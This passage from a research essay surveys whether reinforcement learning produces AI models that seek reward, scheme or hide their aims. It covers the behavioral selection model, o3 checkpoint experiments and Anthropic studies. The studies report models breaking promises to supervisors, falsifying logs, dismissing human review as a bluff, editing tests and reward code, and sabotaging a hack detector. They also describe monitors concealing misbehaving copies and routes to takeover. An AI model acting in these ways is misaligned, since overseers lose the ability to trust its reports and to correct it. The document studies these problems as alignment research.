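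Christiano is more persuaded by another objection, that deliberately optimising reward may score hardly any better than a large collection of habits, in which case training would favour it only slightly. He puts the chance that training produces reward maximisers at about 50%, and thinks the objections are stronger against the claim that this is certain than against a 50% estimate.

Ngo replies to Cotra that any prediction about a really new situation assumes something about motives, even if nobody states the assumption. The coin game supports him. Its agent had an excellent record of earning reward in training, but a prediction based on that record would have failed as soon as the coin moved. Christiano could reply that the coin never moved in training, whereas developers train language models on very varied tasks. But no training task gives a model a real chance to take over a data centre,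 so a good record on those tasks is weak evidence about what the model would do if it had that chance.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and his Redwood Research colleague Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 as a way to organise these possibilities. In this model, motives compete for influence over what an AI does. A motive gains influence if the actions it recommends cause the training process to strengthen it. Applied to the date library, a simplified version of their causal graph looks like this:

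actions → tests pass → reward → return on each action → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. "Influence in deployment" means that a motive still shapes the released model's behaviour. Redwood Research describes three families of motive that can all achieve this influence about as well as any motive could.

Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment itself or at something shortly before it, such as reward. Schemers aim at something after it, such as power in ten years' time, and need the influence to get there. Models in the third family have a mix of aims from further back in the causal chain that leads to influence. A coding agent might like passing tests, dislike compiler warnings and copy the style of the surrounding code, and these habits together might score as well as deliberately pursuing reward. Models from all three families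 can write the same code and receive the same reward.

When motives score equally well, which one emerges depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, meaning anything other than the score that makes training more likely to settle on one motive than another. These priors decide the outcome only if the scores are very close, because a small advantage compounds over training. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a motive at the start of training, and that a slightly better score multiplies its relative weight by 1.01 at every update. After 1,000 updates, the odds are about 21 to 1 in its favour. If the multiplier is 1.001, they are still about 370 to 1 against it.

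One such prior is simplicity. Every task strengthens an aim that applies to all tasks, while only date tasks strengthen a trick for passing date tests. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers over a patchwork of such tricks. But a schemer also has to work out that a good score serves its long-term goal, and check that it is still the best way to reach that goal. If this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, the reasoning may disappear, and the model would then seek the score for its own sake.

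A reader of the essay doubts that aiming at reward reduces what a model has to learn. "Seek reward" replaces only "do well on tests", which is a tiny part of what a coding agent has to learn. The agent still has to know how dates work, for example, so learning to seek reward may not save enough to be worthwhile. This objection seems serious to me where the grader is obvious, because knowing that the work is being scored then helps little. It is weaker where graders differ from task to task, since a model that can work out what each grader rewards doesn't have to learn every grader's criteria separately.

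Under inoculation prompting, a model that wants to follow instructions, as developers would like, can score nearly as well as one that wants reward. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge.

### A toy model of when reward-seeking spreads

A mathematical model from 2026 examines how the variety of training tasks might affect the outcome. It divides attempts at a task into those in which the AI reasons about earning reward and acts on that, and those in which it relies on skills particular to the task. The expected reward in one environment is

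J = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here *p* is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, *s* is the average reward of those attempts, and *l* is the average reward of the others. Training can increase all three. In the interesting case, *p* starts out tiny and *s* starts out greater than *l*, so reward-seeking gets more reward on average but the AI hardly ever tries it.

Reward-seeking is at a serious disadvantage if it starts out rare. In an example with invented numbers, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.7 and *l* is 0.3. Training follows the slope of *J*, and each quantity is equally easy to change on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability). On that scale, *l* at first rises about 500 times as fast as *p*. The task skills may therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and once they do, reward-seeking has no advantage.

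Training on more environments can reverse this. The toy model assumes that lessons about reward-seeking carry over from one environment to another much more than task skills do. If half of each lesson about reward-seeking carried over among 1,000 environments, and task skills didn't carry over at all, reward-seeking would get a boost of about 500, roughly enough to cancel the handicap. In the model, reward-seeking wins above a critical number of environments, which is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. Simulations in which lessons carried over less between dissimilar environments showed the same pattern. Those simulations involved a manual adjustment of scale, so only the trend is meaningful, not the critical numbers themselves.

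The result is troubling if its assumptions hold, because developers want to train on as many kinds of task as they can. Several readers questioned them. One pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward, and the toy model's author agreed. Varied training should therefore favour many general skills, including harmless ones.

The same reader raised the possibility that reward-seeking depends on task skill without adding to it. An agent that knows exactly what the tests check still has to fix the date arithmetic, and if thinking about the tests doesn't help it do so, training shouldn't favour that thinking. Another reader suggested that aims tied to a particular task might make the best strategies easier to find.

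The author cautions against taking the details too seriously, since real attempts don't fall neatly into two kinds and lessons from different environments don't simply add up. As a next step, the author proposes small experiments with language models to measure how well each kind of lesson carries over. Even if researchers correctly predicted that reward-seeking would spread, they still wouldn't know how the AI would behave afterwards. The author notes that a reward-seeker might behave perfectly well in an unfamiliar situation if it asked itself what a good grader would reward there.

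### Episode reward, return and influence

If training does produce a fitness-seeker, the danger depends on what it seeks. In the classic case, the model seeks reward on the current episode. Redwood Research expects developers to notice such a model fairly early, because it can get that reward only during the episode and may not care who finds out later. If its attempt is failing, it might cheat blatantly to raise its score. Such a model is more dangerous if it treats a long deployment as one episode, or if copies working on different episodes learn to cooperate.

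A second kind of model pursues a high return on each action. When a single reward arrives at the end of the episode and later rewards count in full, every action's return equals the episode's reward. The two kinds of model then behave identically, so training can't favour either.

Maximising the return on an action differs from maximising the total reward for an episode when developers score the steps separately, as in Google DeepMind's MONA method. Suppose that at step 5 a coding agent can write a plan that the overseer will like but that makes the tests at step 40 more likely to fail. A model that maximises the return on the action writes the plan, because under MONA the later tests don't affect the return on step 5. A model that maximises the episode's total would also take the tests into account.

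Redwood Research thinks the second kind might be safer, since taking over in a single action would be nearly impossible. Developers could try to produce one with MONA and then tell it that the overseer's approval no longer counts. Each action would then serve the final reward again, so the model should be just as useful. A takeover would require coordination across many actions, but Mallen thinks this might happen, as it might across separate copies of a model. He also thinks this aim is less plausible if an "action" is a single token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step.

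The third kind, a deployment influence-seeker, wants to be the model used in deployment and will give up reward to get there. It would try to hide anything that might lead developers to replace it. As a monitor, it might keep quiet about a misbehaving copy if reporting it could get both withdrawn. It differs from a schemer mainly in how far ahead it looks. It cares about surviving the current round of selection or lasting through a deployment, whereas a schemer may care about what happens decades later.

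Redwood Research thinks influence-seekers are at high risk of eventually taking over, since nobody can remove an AI that has total power. It also argues that a deployed model already has most of the influence it can get in the near term, so a weak desire for longer-lasting influence may come to matter more. Some influence-seekers might settle for a minor role, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs, and developers could offer them one in exchange for admitting what they want.

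Some training methods could also favour a model that wants to beat its own copies, because they score each attempt at a task against the average of several attempts. If four attempts all pass, none gains anything, but if one could make the other three fail, it would score 0.75 above the average. A model that wants to beat its copies might at least be bad at conspiring with them. Redwood Research also describes a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever earns reward. Such a model might behave better if someone convinced it that this belief was wrong.

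### One episode or every episode

A reward-seeker might also care about the rewards of all its copies. That would make it much more like a schemer, because it would have a reason to cooperate with them and to hide its aim from developers. Anders Woodruff and Mallen gave a 55% chance to reward-seekers that care only about the current episode, and they base much of that estimate on what happens when training episodes affect one another.

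Suppose two copies are repairing different parts of the date library, and the first can help the second. Helping lowers the first copy's reward by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.3. A model that seeks reward for every copy will help. But if the developers score each part separately, the optimiser makes helping less likely, because it counts only the first copy's loss of 0.1. (If one score covered both parts, helping would raise it, but the two repairs would then be a single episode.) A model that tries to rig the training environment to benefit later episodes has a similar problem, because it wastes effort now and a monitor may catch it.

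Woodruff and Mallen note that current training mostly lacks these interactions, so a model could keep a wider aim without having to hide it. They expect this to change as companies train agents to work together on shared code. Training could then either narrow the model's aim to its own episode or teach it to conceal the wider one.

Narrowing the aim may require only a small change to the weights, because the wider and narrower aims are both about reward and differ mainly in what the model counts as itself. A model that aimed to get reward for its copies would also keep finding chances to do so during training, and each time it took one, training could weaken that aim. A model that aimed to make paperclips would have no chance to make any during training, so it could wait until afterwards.

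On the other side, a reward-seeker already studies its overseers, so it has much of the knowledge it would need to conceal an aim. Developers also discard models that fail their tests, which gives a model a reason to pass only if it cares about episodes beyond the present one.

Whether training produces models that maximise reward depends largely on how models come to think of themselves. Woodruff and Mallen mention that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the individual conversation. This is weak evidence, since a model could have learned such remarks from fiction.

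### Penalising the misconduct that developers see

When developers catch a model cheating, they can penalise the cheating and continue training, but Cotra argues that this makes things worse in the long run. In her story, Magma catches some of Alex's early misconduct and penalises it with negative reward, and Alex becomes more careful about what Magma could catch. Redwood Research calls this a ratchet. Each round of punishment leaves a better-hidden or more patient version of the same strategy, until the developers see no misconduct.

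Mallen extends the argument to fitness-seekers. A reward-seeker may reveal itself in the honest test, when developers offer it control of its own training. If they train against that behaviour, the model may just learn not to believe the offer. The training may also produce an influence-seeker or a schemer, which the test would not expose. Redwood Research adds that the early misconduct may never look bad enough to make a company stop and find the cause. A company in a race could then release a model it knows is misaligned, train the warning signs away, or fall behind.

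Failing to catch every cheat is not enough to produce the ratchet. Suppose that out of 100 models, 10 are well-meaning, 60 cheat openly and 30 cheat carefully. If the developers discard every open cheat, 40 models remain, and the well-meaning share rises from 10% to 25%. The remaining cheats are all hidden, which is dangerous if the developers become overconfident, but the average model is better than before.

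Retraining the open cheats is different because it turns each of them into another kind of model. If all 60 become careful cheats, 90 of the hundred models are hiding something. If 40 become well-meaning and the other 20 become careful cheats, 50 are hiding something. The ratchet is therefore a claim about which of these changes training produces more easily.

Penalising a model for cheating could make it stop or make it cheat more carefully. A model can become a careful cheat by changing its beliefs about what gets caught, which may be a smaller change than losing its motive to cheat. But a model that cheats out of scattered habits has no central motive to preserve, and penalties on many kinds of cheating might weaken the habits one by one. "Don't cheat" is also a simpler rule than "don't cheat where someone might look", although a model that follows the simpler rule misses out on reward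 whenever it could have gained by cheating undetected.

Developers could get evidence about the ratchet by keeping some of their best graders out of training. They would penalise the cheating they caught, then check how much the cheating that only the reserved graders could detect had changed. A similar fall in both would count against the ratchet, while no change or a rise in the cheating only the reserved graders could detect would support it. Redwood Research recommends holding back high-quality oversight in this way, but warns that keeping evaluations out of the training loop isn't enough. Other changes to training can teach a model to avoid notice in general, so developers also need to understand why an intervention improved the results.

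A patient enough model would also pass the reserved checks. In an appendix on Cold Takes, Cotra wrote that she could not easily describe a simple near-term experiment that would change her mind very much, because the models of the time lacked the creativity and awareness to play the training game. That argument is weaker now than in 2022, because researchers have since seen models reason about reward without being trained to. Researchers could run the comparison with reserved graders on current models, but it would test only the early stages of the ratchet, while models still make mistakes that a good grader can catch.

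## Experiments on whether models follow their grader

Researchers can test whether a coding agent is trying to fix bugs or to get a high score by changing what it believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with several checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, so comparing an early one with a late one can show what the training in between changed.

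### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to state the new belief in the prompt, but capable models distrust such statements. In one trial, a model sided with users against the stated grader because it reasoned that the real graders would reward this, so seeking reward can make a model look loyal to users in such an experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict between users and grader as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

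Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic-document finetuning, further training a model on invented documents that treat certain claims as true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each set of claims, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. One is a transcript of a company meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment. The documents describe only what each party prefers or rewards, because a model that read about other AI systems obeying their graders might simply imitate those systems. The researchers then gave the finetuned model an ordinary programming task without mentioning the claims in the prompt.

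Planting a single belief gave misleading results. The team trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership endorsed EU law. Similarly, a model that wants to please users could follow the grader's taste because it sees it as evidence of what users want.

To rule this out, the team set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature *f*, such as double quotation marks, and a rival authority prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

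gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here R is the share of answers with the feature, G is the grader and D is the rival. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the rival would have a negative gap.

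Percentage points are a poor measure when a feature is already very rare or very common, so the team also reports the gap in log-odds. This replaces each rate R with

logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

before subtracting. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only about 1.2.

Most of the experiments used three coding style choices: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The experiments set the grader against the general community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control, because the team expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

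### What changed during o3's training

The team tested four checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. They then gave the copies 14 coding evaluations.

Averaged over those evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever other authority it was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed much less. If later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to authority in general, all the gaps should have grown. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on a set of longer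 programming exercises.

Following the grader's taste in quotation marks does the user little harm. The team therefore ran two further tests in which following the grader could mean being dishonest. In the first, Broken Promises Coding, the agent has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish the job. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. The agents broke their promise at these rates:

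| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On these figures, believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In the second test, Log Falsification, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

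The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before anyone finetuned it. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed very little, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly put a stop to the broken promises. One plausible explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. (The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate.)

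The 9% figure is partly encouraging, because the model kept its word most of the time even though the documents behind the figure also taught it that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A reward-seeker can evidently be honest when it believes that its grader values honesty. But developers would then rely on the model's beliefs about its grader, which they can't easily inspect and which may be wrong or absent in deployment.

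### Models whose aims are known

Nobody knows what o3 was aiming at, so the team also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three evaluations it usually did, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this more to that model's training than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

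A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the grader. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The gap on list-building style, averaged over the grader's three rivals, was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to hack. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected its gpt-oss model more deeply than its Kimi model.

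This is good evidence that the gap measures something real, because the synthetic documents never mention editing test files. A model that had learned only that one trick would have no reason to change how it builds lists. The starting figure of 33 points is also informative. It comes from a released model, so a lean towards the grader isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints, although Kimi's 2 points suggest that it varies a good deal between models. (The documents were all about OpenAI, which may have made them less relevant to Kimi.)

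The evidence about training itself is narrower, because it comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short tasks, and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released. The finetuning could have changed the models in unintended ways, and the team did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. A small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret, because the model may not have come to believe the documents. More capable models may also learn to recognise planted beliefs and stop acting on them.

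The method's largest gap is that it can't identify a model's motive. A schemer would follow the grader too, so developers can't determine which kind of model they have from either the rise during o3's training or the 87% figure.

### What models write about their graders

Many reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which is another source of evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the same part of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. An agent fixing the date library would be metagaming if it wondered what hidden tests someone might run later. It could then ignore those tests, so metagaming doesn't imply reward-seeking.

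Metagaming became more common over the run, in tests of both alignment and ability. Remarks that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests, although this part of the training included no such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in Log Falsification metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also started searching its environment for a grader and using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking.

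More reasoning about oversight did not make the model behave better or worse in any consistent way. In one test the model tells a safety board how much power it would like, and its rate of misaligned answers was high at the start and about as high at the end. Safety training also had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
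| Deliberately underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The result in the last row could be a success, or the model could have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. Metagaming was very rare in real use. OpenAI found and manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of a separate sample of ChatGPT's turns.

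### An odd number or an even one

The realistic tests left doubt about how the model interpreted the situation. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), a companion to the work on metagaming, reduces the problem to a single choice. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number, such as an even one, and a tag hinting that an odd number will earn the reward. The model "games" the task if it follows the hint.

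Across many wordings of the instructions, the late o3 checkpoint gamed more often than both the early one and the released o3. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply following any odd-looking tag. When the experimenters wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to reason in, the checkpoint worked through the code without running it and still followed the hint.

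The model followed the hint less often, but still sometimes, when told that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. When the prompt gave the share of answers that someone would audit, the model took some notice, but it sometimes gamed the task even when an audit was almost certain. In another version, the prompt stated that a human would read the model's reasoning if it disobeyed. In some runs the model convinced itself that this was a bluff, reasoning that nobody could review such a large dataset.

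In the comments on the post, one reader argues that this looks like a model interested only in reward on the current episode, because a schemer, or a model that wants to be deployed, would avoid such an obvious hack that could alert the developers. A member of the research team replies that "we can't tell what it is". The checkpoint had received no safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. A model with long-term aims might also correctly judge that developers would release it despite a cheat on a toy problem. The researcher does doubt that this model had a coherent long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough to pursue one.

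The reader's argument would be stronger for a model that had been through safety training and had learned that cheating might lead to retraining. The toy task is better evidence that this checkpoint follows signs of reward than that it has no other goals.

### Habit or flexible pursuit

A critic of this research suspects that many of the faults people notice in everyday use are just habits. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". The critic reports that Anthropic's Opus models readily agree that a user dislikes exaggerated claims of success, then go on making them. A model flexibly trying to please the user, or even to please a gullible judge of its work, would stop. The critic also objects to the idea of reasoning "outside the story", because a model receives only text and has to guess where all of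 it came from.

One of the metagaming researchers answered that evidence across models increasingly contradicts this view, and pointed to the experiments with contrasting documents. The critic called those experiments very interesting, but already agreed that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The remaining dispute is over how much of a model's ordinary behaviour comes from such adaptation.

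A reflex shouldn't change when only the model's beliefs about the grader change, so the experiments' 78-point gap on broken promises is hard to attribute to reflexes alone. But Højmark and colleagues accept that reward-seeking depends on context, and a model might pursue reward flexibly on tasks that resemble its training while acting out of habit elsewhere. Another commenter suggests that much normal, helpful behaviour also comes from reinforcement learning. When the prompts are realistic and the grader applies many criteria, a model can't easily guess what will score well, so doing what the user wants may be its best strategy.

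### Grader awareness that never reaches the page

A model can think about its grader without writing anything down. Anthropic has looked for this inside its models and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* (2026), a news report from DeepLearning.AI, reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model knew it was being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes. In those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) warns more generally that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and that evaluators from the same model family may share the model's blind spots.

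The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers two versions of one model. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and checked the results with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the same activity. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial summary of the card, reports that the model had hidden awareness of the grader in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, and seemed to be trying to exploit it in about 6%. The 24% covers only the riskiest environments, so it can't be compared with the 5% for Opus 4.8.

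Most of this awareness looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work. To test whether it affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed it by steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs). The model then earned less reward and showed less of several habits that graders appeared to encourage. These were mainly habits of presentation, which Digital Applied describes as hedging, remarks such as "as you asked", and displays of transparency. Suppressing the awareness caused no striking increase in misaligned behaviour.

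That last result is mildly reassuring, because if the model had been behaving well only because it expected a grader, making it less aware of graders should have made it behave worse. But steering may suppress only part of a model's representation of its situation, and this kind of test could miss a serious motive that appears only in rare circumstances.

Anthropic also found that these internal signs were less active in deployment, and Digital Applied gives a figure of about 3%. This suggests the model does not treat all its work as a graded exercise. When the researchers made training environments look more like real use, some of the coding habits changed substantially while grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the setting must also affect how the model behaves in deployment.

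### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, an early study from Anthropic, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could progress gradually from following a grader's taste to the much more drastic step of attacking the grader. They took an assistant trained only to be helpful and put it through a series of tasks whose graders were progressively easier to abuse. In an early task it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete.

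The last task gave the model access to a mock copy of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward. The researchers never trained the model on this task. It rewrote the function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A version that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Training the model not to flatter or falsify checklists made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

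The study showed that a model that learns small cheats can go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. This happened in only about 0.14% of trials, even though the researchers had designed the training to lead the model towards tampering step by step. The tampering involved editing one file in a mock-up, so the model didn't have to resist anyone. The model was far less capable than today's, so the exact rate is now mainly of historical interest.

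### From test hacks to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used more realistic training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it several ways to cheat, mainly through synthetic documents. These included ending the program with a success signal before any test has run, and returning an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

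The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do badly on a range of alignment tests unrelated to passing unit tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half its answers about how to hide malicious aims behind a friendly reply. They also had the model work on the code for their own study, including a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage that work in 12% of runs, and its detectors were 65% as effective as a normal model's.

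Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

These results are more alarming than the 2024 ones, but they are weak evidence that a reward maximiser would seize control. Sabotaging the detector earned the model no reward in those runs, so a pure maximiser would have needed some reason to do it, such as expecting the detector to lower its scores later. The more natural explanation is that the model had learned something about what kind of agent it was. Its training text presents cheating as something an untrustworthy character does, so rewarding it for cheating may have strengthened that character's other traits as well.

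The o3 run suggests that a strong interest in reward and a general hostility to oversight need not develop together, which supports treating them as separate problems. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the late checkpoint some of the same alignment tests, found no misaligned answers and never saw it adopt a villainous persona. Successful cheating had also stayed very rare in its training environments. So o3 came to care more about its grader without the broad malice of Anthropic's model, whose training had rewarded cheating heavily. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways.

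### Giving permission to cheat

If the harm comes from what cheating implies about the model, developers can try to change the implication. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model that cheating is allowed, but only during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues illustrated the principle by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish the model's default.

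MacDiarmid and colleagues applied this to their coding tasks by adding a single line to the prompt. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. This result is the strongest evidence for the method. It also supports the explanation about character, because the cheating and the rewards stayed the same and only their meaning changed.

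Inoculation doesn't make a model stop cheating, and it leaves open what happens when a deployed model meets a prompt that resembles the permission to cheat. Højmark and colleagues warn that inoculated models can still generalise badly. They cite Dubiński and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which describes how common remedies can hide misalignment behind particular triggers. They expect inoculation to help in part because it narrows the difference between what developers intend and what the grader rewards. A model that has learned to look for what the grader rewards may still do so without permission.

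Redwood Research has proposed handling the same problem by giving the model a "spillway" motivation, a fairly harmless wish to score well. The name comes from the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam. If the model already has this wish when training rewards cheating, training can reinforce the wish instead of a more dangerous motive. Under inoculation, the model cheats because it has permission, so training reinforces following instructions instead.

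Redwood argues for this from how training assigns credit, and the experimental support is indirect. The Anthropic results fit the idea that the motive behind a cheat affects what else the model learns. The o3 results also fit it, since the model grew more interested in the grader without becoming generally malicious. But a wish to score well is harmless only while the model believes the grader wants something harmless. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when it thought the grader wanted the task finished.

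A spillway also makes good results on alignment tests less informative, because a model that wants to score well will try to score well on those tests too. Developers who deliberately create a spillway would need to be confident that they can satisfy or redirect this desire in deployment. A direct test would compare models trained with and without a spillway on the same exploitable tasks.

### Offering the model its own reward

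None of these experiments distinguishes a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's honest test is meant to do this by truthfully offering the model control over its reward. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should accept, while one hiding a longer-term aim should refuse.

The offer works only if the model believes it, and o3's behaviour gives several reasons to doubt that it would. The late checkpoint dismissed a plain statement about human review as a bluff. Other models took a stated grader preference for a trap. Nearly any mention of reward led to long reasoning about what the experimenters wanted the model to think they wanted. Researchers have contributed to this distrust by routinely testing alignment in invented companies with invented threats. A model that has met or read about many of these tests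 would be right to be wary of a generous offer.

Disbelief mainly makes a refusal weaker evidence of a hidden aim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to want only reward on the episode or to be hiding a longer-term aim, and that a model with a hidden aim always declines. A model that wants only reward accepts if it believes the offer and declines otherwise. If it believes the offer 90% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a hidden aim from 50% to about 91%. If it believes the offer only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the probability to just 56%.

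An acceptance is more informative, but the toy task with odd and even numbers is a reason not to read too much into one. A model that expects no consequences may take the reward whatever its deeper aims are, and a model with a long-term goal may have found that taking available reward without thinking is a good rule. The test would work best on a model that understands what it could lose by accepting.

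Developers could make the offer more believable by keeping it every time and publishing the results, so that later models learn about the practice from their training text. They could also finetune a copy of the model on documents that accurately describe the offer, as Højmark and colleagues did with fictional documents. For either approach to work, developers need to keep honest offers clearly distinct from the deceptive scenarios they use elsewhere, because a model that has learned that researchers' promises are usually part of a test has very little reason to believe a new one.

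## How well models trained on reward do work that is hard to check

A model that follows its grader will do good work only where the grader can recognise it. For the date library, thorough hidden tests can catch most of the faults a user would care about. But a reviewer of a research report may see very little of what makes it right or wrong, so a model can get a high reward for poor work without tampering with anything.

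### An hour with a research report

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in 2019 under the heading "you get what you measure". He argued that machine learning is best at improving what people can score quickly, so it might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime.

Suppose a company asks an agent whether to replace the software library it uses to handle dates with a rival, and bases the agent's reward on what a reviewer can check in an hour. The reviewer can confirm that the report's references exist, that its charts match its tables and that its speed test runs, but she can't find out whether the test dates resemble the ones customers use, or how many other speed tests the agent ran and left out of the report.

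Suppose, with invented numbers, that thirty things make such a report good, the reviewer can check ten of them, and the agent has time to get twenty right. An agent that spreads its effort evenly gets twenty of the thirty right and scores about 6.7 out of 10. An agent that does only the ten checkable things scores 10 out of 10, so the optimiser strengthens its behaviour even though its report is half as good as the first agent's.

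The reviewer could choose her ten checks at random each time, so that the agent wouldn't know what to neglect. But if fifteen of the thirty things take more than an hour to check, she can only choose from the other fifteen, and the agent still gains nothing by working on the ones she can't check.

This kind of scoring also discourages a model from admitting problems in its work. Suppose the reviewer takes off two points for each problem she knows about, and finds a fifth of the problems the model hides. The model loses two points for a problem it admits, but only 0.4 on average for one it hides. Admitting problems scores higher on average only if the penalty for a hidden problem she finds is more than five times the penalty for an admitted one.

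None of this requires the model to know about reward. Training can strengthen a habit of leaving problems out of the summary just because reports that mention fewer problems score better.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Automatic tests don't remove the difficulty of checking a model's work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives each model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

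GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

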